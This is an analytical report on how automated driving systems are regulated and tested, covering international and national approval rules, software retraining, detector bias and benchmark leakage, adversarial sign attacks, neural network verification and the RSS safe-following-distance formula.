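The rules include little that is specific to learned components. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), published by the European association of car-parts suppliers, calls them "strictly technology-neutral", meaning that the same requirements apply whether a car relies on hand-written rules, several learned modules or one end-to-end model. The draft did contain a statement on artificial intelligence, which CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA sought to clarify in December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), but the rules focus on how the car behaves and how the company manages safety. Whether the training images include enough people in wheelchairs, for example, is left to the safety case, and may go unchecked unless the developer or the auditor thinks of it.

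A separate WP.29 group on AI is collecting definitions, examples of use and existing literature for a reference document, which it plans to submit in June 2027. The document should help authorities use the same terms, but it will not by itself oblige manufacturers to do anything.

New obligations are more likely to come from Phase 2 of the work on automated driving, whose first official meeting is on 7–11 December 2026 in The Hague. The Phase 2 group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Its list of topics includes end-to-end models, and Japan has since submitted a paper on how hard it is to trace their decisions.

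The European Commission's proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Every car in a fleet may run the same model and react to an unusual situation in the same way, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Smart Cities Dive reported that some of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic when a blackout in San Francisco darkened traffic signals. If fifty cars stopped at dark crossings, they could close off a neighbourhood to ambulances, and an audit of how a single car behaves would not reveal that risk.

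Britain wants clearer rules for remote support. Its paper distinguishes remote assistance and remote driving from observing the fleet and from disabling the driving system until somebody lifts the restriction. It also suggests possible requirements for what a car must do when expected help does not arrive. Help could easily fail to arrive in a blackout, when many cars may need it at once.

The Commission also wants measurable definitions of the occurrences that manufacturers must report. One candidate measure is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. Britain found the current definition of a "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent. If companies classify the same minor collision differently, differences between their reports may reflect how they classify collisions more than how their vehicles drive.

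Another proposal would add leading indicators to this monitoring. The Commission reported tests on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. This is a good score, but regulators need help predicting from months of ordinary trips whether a fleet will have more crashes, which is harder than recognising a crash.

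### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify their vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be specific and objective. The standards cover things like brakes and mirrors but do not yet include a test of whether an automated system can drive. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes federal oversight after deployment as a combination of compulsory crash reports, defect investigations and recalls.

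On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the cars met all applicable federal standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry called an audit query, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far the certification relied on Tesla's decision that certain standards did not apply.

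NHTSA is auditing Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, but the audit began when the cars were already in service. The standards Tesla certified against contain no test of driving ability, so even if NHTSA accepts Tesla's reasoning completely, that will not establish that the Cybercab brakes in time for pedestrians.

To fill this gap, NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles and tests to measure them. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency aimed to finish this work before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027 on possible new chapters, including ones on safety cases, management systems and remote assistance.

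Congress has considered going further with the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without manual controls. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill on 10 February. In August, Ahsan and colleagues wrote that the country still had no unified federal framework.

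The draft bill included safety cases, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that it did not require companies to submit them routinely to the regulator. This is a serious objection. A company benefits from the discipline of writing a safety case even if it only keeps it on file, but nobody outside the company can find the flaws until a crash prompts an investigation.

### State permits

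Without federal rules, states decide who may operate. Ahsan and colleagues compared nine states and the District of Columbia and found that their requirements differ widely. Georgia and North Carolina require little more than registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a formal self-certification and reporting.

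California has the most elaborate system, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment. A robotaxi company needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates the vehicle and its technology, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. These permits depend on a certified operational design domain. Texas has required state authorisation only since September 2025. Its brief statute requires a recording device, among other things, but the state defines no operational design domain.

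Cities have little say in regulating driverless vehicles. Local agencies in California have very limited authority over them, and Texas and Pennsylvania forbid local governments to regulate them. A fire chief whose crews keep encountering stopped robotaxis has good evidence about their safety but no power to withdraw a permit. Consumer Reports wants any federal system to preserve the role of state and local officials because they see how the cars behave around schools and emergency vehicles. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but it should at least give those officials a way to send their evidence to whoever can act on it.

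### The EU, Britain and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets detailed EU rules for type approval of the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its introductory text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, provides for a safety management system, parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging simulation results, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use. These elements resemble those of the UN rules, but common scenario parameters for manufacturers and authorities leave each company less room to choose its own tests.

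Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024 but needs further regulations before the full system can operate. The government set a target of the second half of 2027, and its 2026 consultation on the careful-driver standard is part of preparing those regulations. Under the Act, ministers authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for how each vehicle drives. The audit depends heavily on evidence from the company itself, so it matters that withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

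On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and trucks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. A Chinese representative said the country had based its rule on the draft global regulation but added more detailed provisions. For example, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must be capable of changing lanes, aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and switch on the hazard lights, all of which an examiner can check on a test track.

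### When a developer retrains the model

An authority approves a particular version of the software, which a robotaxi company may replace within weeks. According to a paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and have assessed again before releasing it as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156.

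Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement about whether an update affects anything covered by an existing approval and, if it does, goes back to the authority. This judgement is straightforward for a new map display but harder for a retrained large model, because retraining can change behaviour well beyond the fault it was meant to fix, as Ullrich and colleagues warned.

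| Regime | What happens after retraining |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The manufacturer follows the update process in Regulation 156. Phase 2 will consider thresholds for system updates. |
| EU type approval | The manufacturer reports changes to the approved details, and the authority decides whether it needs new tests. |
| US federal rules | There is no prior approval to renew. The manufacturer remains responsible for compliance, and NHTSA can investigate defects. |
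| California | The state sets conditions for modifying and renewing permits, which depend on the certified operational design domain. |
| Pennsylvania | Approval lasts until a material change. Expanding the operational design domain requires a new application. |
| Britain | Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle no longer meets the legal test. |
| China | A separate mandatory standard, GB 44496, covers software updates. |

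An authority can easily notice when a company expands into a new district, but not when it retrains a model that still drives the same streets at the same speeds, even though the new model may handle pedestrians quite differently. Pennsylvania's rule, for example, depends on what counts as a "material change". A company could reasonably argue that each small correction is not material, even if many of them together may change the driving considerably.

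The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would audit how a company handles data, develops and tests models, and controls changes. They would then not need to approve each model update or design AI tests for each product. This is a realistic way to limit the workload, since no authority could reassess every version from every company in depth. However, as with AMLAS, a company can follow the process perfectly and still overlook a hazard.

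A sensible compromise would be to audit the process and also require independent tests of some updates, with more tests for larger changes. The size of a change is hard to measure, because the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how differently a car will drive. Comparing the old and new versions on the same large set of scenarios would be more informative.

### Outcome-based rules or fixed tests?

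These differences reflect a disagreement about what a rule should contain. Outcome-based rules, like the UN's, state the required result and let the manufacturer argue that it has achieved it. CLEPA favours this approach because the same rule can apply to very different designs. The approach also suits a problem in which most hazards are rare, because regulators cannot write a test for every unusual event on a city street, but a duty to avoid unreasonable risk covers all of them, including those nobody has foreseen.

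Critics reply that a duty is hard to enforce without a way to measure compliance. Consumer Reports says that comparison with a careful human driver is useful as a general concept but insufficient without objective criteria. It warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if nobody independent evaluates them. Morrison wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. With fixed tests, every company also faces the same requirements, and the results depend less on the auditor's skill.

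In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, and another 20% supported it somewhat. This support doesn't show that such a test would work. When a person passes an eye test, an examiner can infer something about how they will see in other situations, because human eyes work in much the same way. But a neural network that detects every pedestrian in an official test may still miss one in an unusual coat.

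Learned systems also make fixed tests easier to game, even unintentionally. Once a regulator publishes a scenario, developers will include it in their training and testing, and the pass rate will rise faster than overall safety. Examiners could reduce this problem by publishing only the type of scenario and choosing details such as a pedestrian's clothing, speed and hiding place on the day of the test.

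Regulators can require both a safety case and fixed tests. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to meet fixed standards even if they also submit a safety case, and this seems right. Fixed tests cannot establish that a car is safe, but they can expose an unsafe one with little effort. They are especially useful after retraining, because an authority can rerun a hundred track or simulator tests on every new version but cannot reread the entire safety case every few weeks.

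## Testing learned components on data

The cheapest tests to repeat after retraining use recorded images and don't require a car. Developers record real streets, people label the pedestrians, vehicles and signs in each image, and a computer compares the model's output with the labels. The developers train the model on some of the recordings and test it on the rest, called held-out data, to check that it has not merely memorised its training images.

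### What the scores measure

A detector's recall is the share of real pedestrians that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. If the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the detector reports 980, of which 950 are real, its recall is 95%, its miss rate is 5%, and its precision is about 97%. By convention, a detection counts as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

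Recall depends heavily on how confident the detector must be before it reports a pedestrian. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7% of them when every detection counted, but 61% when only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. Cascade R-CNN missed 1% and 11% respectively. A recall figure therefore means little unless the developer also states the confidence threshold and the number of false alarms at that threshold.

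Hawkins combines missed stop signs, false detections and position errors into a single score, mean average precision, and requires at least 0.90. A single score makes models easier to compare, but two models could both score 0.90 while one misses more signs and the other misplaces more. Hawkins therefore asks for a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies each underlying safety requirement.

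A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are real people. This matters if the car uses the score to decide how cautiously to drive. But a score that is well calibrated in clear weather may not be in fog. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* that confidence does not guarantee correctness once conditions change.

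A common measure for prediction models is the average distance between the forecast path and the path the person or vehicle took. Suppose one in 20 people waiting at the kerb steps out. A model that always predicts waiting will be almost perfectly accurate for the other 19, so its average error will be low even though it misses the only dangerous case. A calibration test would expose the problem, because the model should give such people about a 5% chance of stepping out.

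### Slicing the operational design domain

Missing a pedestrian 80 metres away is usually harmless because the car has time to detect them in later frames. At 20 metres and 50 km/h, the car would reach them in less than a second and a half. Recall by distance is therefore much more informative than overall recall. A test can also leave out the people who are hardest to detect. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed a common convention and counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so their results don't show how often the detectors miss someone half hidden by a parked van.

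Lighting matters just as much. Automatic emergency braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, according to the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The technology is improving. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60% of night-time tests, up from none in 2019. An AAA fact sheet (2025) puts the figure at 95% by day with the dummy in high-visibility clothing. These are driver-assistance systems, but a robotaxi developer who reported one average for day and night would hide the same kind of difference.

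Developers therefore divide the ODD into slices, such as night, heavy rain or children, and report a score for each. The number of slices soon becomes unmanageable. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are about 74,000 combinations to cover with 52,000 images. Even if a third of these combinations cannot occur, there is only about one image for each of the rest.

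Detection of rare road users is similarly difficult to test. If a detector found all of 300 different wheelchair users, a developer could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate for them was below about 1%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 users, again with none missed. Filming the same ten people for longer would not help much, because frames of one person resemble each other.

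### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 100, and the car hits somebody only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is so low that no fleet would ever have such a collision.

A detector might instead miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual coat. These people account for only a tenth of the missed frames, so the average miss rate can still be 1%. But the chance of ten misses in a row is now about 10⁻³, which is 10¹⁷ times higher than if the misses were independent. A per-frame score therefore can't distinguish an extremely safe detector from one that would be dangerous in any busy city.

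Something close to the second case happened on a test track. IIHS drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy at night, under three levels of street lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, much like those on road workers' clothing, the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at any lighting level. The Subaru Forester stopped in every run but one, so the failure was avoidable, but IIHS could not explain it. More frames would not have helped the Honda or the Mazda, because whatever caused the failure was present in all of them.

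Developers should therefore count the people a detector misses for an entire encounter, as well as the frames it gets wrong. They should also test it on many different people. SMIRK's simulator has eight human figures, so even a million frames of them could easily include nobody of the kind that the detector always misses.

The same reasoning applies to redundant sensors. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million. But if the lidar also misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, the rate is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Darkness affects cameras far more than lidar, which is a good reason to carry both, but a parked van blocks both. The developer can test for independence by counting joint misses, but demonstrating a rate of one in a million directly would take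 about three million different people, so in practice the developer has to base the safety case on the causes of the misses.

### New streets and bad weather

Held-out data should be unfamiliar to the model, but it often comes from the same streets as the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this a form of leakage, in which training gives the model information it would not normally have in use. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that the accuracy of models that map the road from sensor data fell sharply on streets absent from the training set, because the models had partly learned to recognise locations and reproduce maps from the training data.

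*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) showed that the problem extends to planning. The study used NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for end-to-end models that scores each planned path out of 100. In the original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues made a new split in which training and test scenes came from different areas, and trained each model on both splits. They compared the results on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither split had used for training. Only the models trained on the original split had usually seen the streets in those scenes before.

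| Model | Average score, original training data | Average score, separate areas | Complete failures, original training data | Complete failures, separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

DrivoR's score fell by 3.4 points, and its complete failures, in which the planned path scores zero, doubled. In the remaining scenes, the models did almost as well as before. The gap was concentrated in places that a training drive had passed. For DiffusionDrive, it was 6.9 points in those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained on the original data also drew roads that no camera could see.

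Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. The two studies used different models and different kinds of scene, so both results may be right.

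Memorizing the streets is legitimate for a robotaxi that stays in one district, but it becomes dangerous when roadworks have moved the lane. It also makes the test score nearly worthless as evidence for expanding into a new area.

Moving to another city is a harder test. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models only on data from Singapore and tested them in Boston. Object detection scored 10.2, against 16.5 for a model trained on both cities, and labelling the layout of the scene scored 43 against 76. The share of planned paths that led to a collision changed proportionally less, rising from 0.37% to 0.44%. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of changing cities, because the Singapore models had less than half as much training data and the other models were trained on Boston's streets. Adding synthetic images in the style of Boston raised the Singapore models'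 scores to 13.1 and 51, so unfamiliar appearance seems to explain part of the loss.

Both experiments score a plan against a recording, but the damage can be greater when the model's own steering determines what happens next. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a policy trained in Boston failed 57.7% of its simulated runs in Singapore. It left the road in 36.0% of runs, collided in 3.9%, and ran out of time in 20.5%. Adapting the policy to Singapore cut the failure rate to 7.7%. Singapore drives on the left, so the change is unusually severe, but a company that expands abroad may well face it.

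A model tested on one car may be less accurate on another. Hawkins's developers accepted images from a different camera because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical, but camera position can also matter. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) found in simulation that detectors trained with cameras on a small car lost considerable accuracy on an SUV, where the cameras sit differently. A developer who fits an approved model to a new vehicle should therefore repeat the tests.

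Fog, changes in brightness and sensor noise also cause large errors. Fang and colleagues let models adjust themselves as conditions changed. Their method compares the car's predicted position with the one it actually reached, and keeps an adjustment only if it reduces the difference. In tests on recorded drives with severe disturbances, this on average recovered only 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and reversed only 30.0% of the increase in collisions. The method would also complicate approval, because a model that adjusts itself in fog is no longer exactly the version that the authority assessed.

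### Objects the model has never seen

A detector assigns each object one of the classes in its training data, but a street can contain objects that belong to none of them. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) mentions a dead animal on the road and a heavy metal object that a detector could misclassify as litter. Out-of-distribution detection is a separate check that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that the car can respond cautiously.

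These checks are getting better at finding real obstacles. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method that detects armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats in lidar data. Two older methods also flagged ordinary tree trunks in the same tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the lowest average false-positive rate among the methods it compares on five road benchmarks. The improvement was clearest on real boxes and pallets.

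Even a low rate of false alarms may be too high for a car. Suppose a check runs on ten frames a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 frames. That is a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If the car averages 15 mph and meets an unforeseen hazard once every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier illustration, there will be about 2,400 false alarms for each real hazard. A car that braked for all of them would itself be dangerous, and a remote assistant who had to review them would soon stop paying attention.

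Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that monitors a prediction model's errors and raises an alarm when their pattern changes. It evaluates the method by the average time between false alarms and the worst-case average delay in detecting a real change. At 50 km/h, a car travels seven metres during a half-second delay. Developers should report both measures, since it is easy to improve one by worsening the other. They should also say where the check works, since some checks, like SMIRK's, are unreliable at close range.

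### Deliberately altered signs

Researchers have repeatedly shown that physical alterations can make a model overlook a traffic sign, but mostly in tests on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, for the NDSS 2025 security conference) reports tests of published attacks on four commercial car models from best-selling US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Of the 30 combinations of car, attack and sign tested, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

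The low average is only partly reassuring, because although most systems resisted the attacks, a few failed completely, and attacks on certain functions succeeded every time. Wang and colleagues kept the car models anonymous, so drivers cannot tell whether theirs is among them.

One likely reason for the low average is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack hides the sign only if the system misses it throughout the approach. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, success rates of roughly 50% to 90% for some published attacks fell to 6.6% or less. Tests on the model alone had therefore greatly overstated the danger of a hidden sign. However, false detections also persist in memory, and tests on the model alone can understate the danger to a pedestrian whom the detector always misses.

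### Children, skin tone and posture

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that leading detectors performed clearly worse on children. Li and colleagues later tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. They did significantly worse on children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. At night, the miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults.

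Even an accurate detector can miss a much larger share of children than adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate in the study, missed 5% of adults but 26% of children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they appear smaller in the image. The data included only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but a gap this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

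The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 30.2% for people with light skin and 29.7% for people with dark skin, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite other research that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The results may depend on the detector and the lighting, and they do not show that detectors generally perform worse for either group.

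Newer work has mostly extended these studies rather than repeated them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier findings that detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, but their own tests concern posture. They found higher miss rates for people seen from the side, people with straight arms, and people with their legs together, as when standing still. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head did. These weaknesses matter in cities, where people crossing the road are usually side-on to the car and parked vehicles often hide their legs. Neither study has a separate category for wheelchair users.

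These detectors work from single camera images. A robotaxi with lidar may do much better, but its developer should still have to show separate results for children.

A car that detects all groups of pedestrians equally well may still treat them unequally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examined general-purpose language models that decide whether to give way. Human drivers show racial and gender biases in this decision, and the models can reproduce them. Tests of recall cannot reveal these biases because they measure only whether the car detects pedestrians.

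### Which errors lead to collisions

Researchers can find out which perception errors matter most by introducing them deliberately and observing what the vehicle does. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a driverless car crossing a junction without traffic lights while other cars passed in front of it. They corrupted the perception data sent to the driving software in about half of the runs. The car crashed in about 1% of the runs without these errors.

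| Error | Odds of a collision, relative to no error | Reduction in closest distance to another car |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | 1.85 m |
| Objects shifted by an angle | 2.5 times | 1.72 m |
| Vehicle that is not there | 2.2 times | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.8 times | 1.11 m |
| Objects shifted in a straight line | 1.5 times (not significant) | 1.52 m |

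Failing to detect a vehicle raised the odds of a collision more than any other error, but four other errors reduced the average closest distance more. A developer who used near misses to judge crash risk would therefore rank the errors wrongly, at least at this junction.

The details of an error affected the odds of a collision more than its type did. When the missed or phantom vehicle was the first in the stream of traffic, the odds were 6.1 times the baseline. When it was the third, they were about a quarter of the baseline, probably because of the particular speeds and positions in the scenario. A recall score would weight the first and third vehicles equally. Shifting objects 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while shifting them to the left had no significant effect.

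Simulations of one junction with no pedestrians cannot establish a general ranking of errors, and another car's planner might cope better with the same errors. Each developer would have to repeat the experiment with its own software, in the situations its safety case identifies as hazardous. Computing power is hardly an obstacle, since Nascimento and colleagues ran all their simulations on an ordinary laptop.

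## Mathematical proof and runtime monitors

Test results cover only the images tested, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Engineers have applied proof to learned networks, to the rules by which a car drives, and to simple backup systems that take over when a learned controller errs. These proofs all rest on assumptions that may not hold on a city street.

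### Proving a property of a network

Neural network verification tries to prove that every input in a specified set produces an output in a specified set of safe outputs. A verification tool proves this, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

A toy steering network has one input, x, which is the car's offset in metres from the centre of its lane, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). It has two neurons. One outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to get the size of the steering correction in degrees. The property to prove is that this correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees.

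Bound propagation passes the whole range of x through the network at once. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, although the property is true, because it includes the case where both neurons output 1, which no single value of x can cause.

The tool can fix this by splitting the range at x = 0. In each half, one neuron stays at 0, so the sum is at most 1 and the property holds. Engineers call this branch and bound. The tool can also track how each neuron depends on x. The first neuron's output never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and the second's never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these limits, x cancels out and the total is 1. The best tools combine both methods, but a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

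*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest annual contest between such tools. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the problems closest to driving and vision were as follows.

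| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (13,000 parameters, 5 inputs) | Advice is acceptable across ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small object detector (52 × 52 pixel images) | Still finds the object after slight pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers (0.9 to 1.8 million parameters) | Same answer after slight pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
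| VGG16 image classifier (138 million parameters) | Same answer after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimator (0.5 to 68 million parameters) | Estimated distance to a vehicle matches the intended one | 8 | 12 | 1 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine what a tool can prove about it. The sign classifiers are tiny compared with VGG16, but they use weights restricted to +1 and −1, and the tool proved nothing about them. The most accurate one classifies 96% of ordinary German test signs correctly, so a network can score well on tests and still have many counterexamples close to ordinary images. The sample was small, however, with three images for each of three networks.

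Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the contest sorts small photographs into ten classes and is right about 83.5% of the time. α,β-CROWN could prove that it stays right under slight pixel changes for only 66% of the photographs, and both figures are far too low for a car.

Verification tools also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one "proved" property had a reported counterexample. The likely cause is rounding, since the competition rules accept counterexamples that miss by up to 0.0001. A car's computer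 rounds too, so a developer should prove a property with some margin. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Why "detects every pedestrian" is not a provable property

To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, a developer would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a definition, and anyone who did could use it as the detector instead of the network.

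Developers can define the set of images that differ only slightly from a photograph of a woman. A proof that a detector finds her in every image in that set shows that faint noise cannot hide her in that photograph. The proof does not cover her turning sideways, because thousands of pixels then change by more than it allows. If the detector missed her in the original photograph, the same method might prove that it misses her in all the similar ones.

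The image generator in the contest partly gets around this. It draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, so the proof covers a range of scenes and not just noise. However, the images are at most 64 × 64 pixels, and the guarantee extends only to scenes that the generator can draw. The proof would not cover a vehicle in fog, for example, if the generator never learned to draw one.

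### A proof about following distance

Another approach assumes that perception is correct and proves properties of the driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "be careful where visibility is limited", into formulas. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision, though a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

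The rule for following another car assumes a worst case in which the lead car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at B, the highest rate the rule allows for. The following car, at speed v_r, has a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which is lower than B.

During the response time, the following car travels v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It then needs (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) to stop. The lead car needs v_f²/(2B). The cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped, so the minimum safe gap is the following car's total distance minus the lead car's, or zero if that is negative:

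d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Suppose both cars are driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The following car travels 7.75 metres during the response time, reaching 16 m/s, and then another 32 metres while braking. The lead car stops in about 14.1 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 25.7 metres.

The rest of the proof is an induction over time. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the car must brake at b or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe. A collision can happen only while the gap is unsafe. Each unsafe period begins at the safe distance, and the formula guarantees that the car can stop in time from there. The same argument then applies to the next unsafe period. With several cars nearby,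 the car applies the rule to each and obeys the strictest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof of the rules for braking and following.

Suppose the lead car is moving at 13 m/s, but the following car's perception system estimates 15 m/s. The following car therefore keeps a gap of 25.7 metres when it needs 29.2. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the following car will hit it at about 19 km/h, even though its planner applied the rule correctly. The theorem still holds, because it assumes the correct speed. Other wrong assumptions have similar effects.

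| What differs from the example | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7 m |
| The lead car can brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 28.5 m |
| The lead car is moving at 13 m/s, not 15 | 29.2 m |
| The following car brakes at 3 m/s², not 4, on a wet road | 36.4 m |
| The response takes 1 second, not 0.5 | 38.1 m |
| The lead car can stop instantly | 39.8 m |

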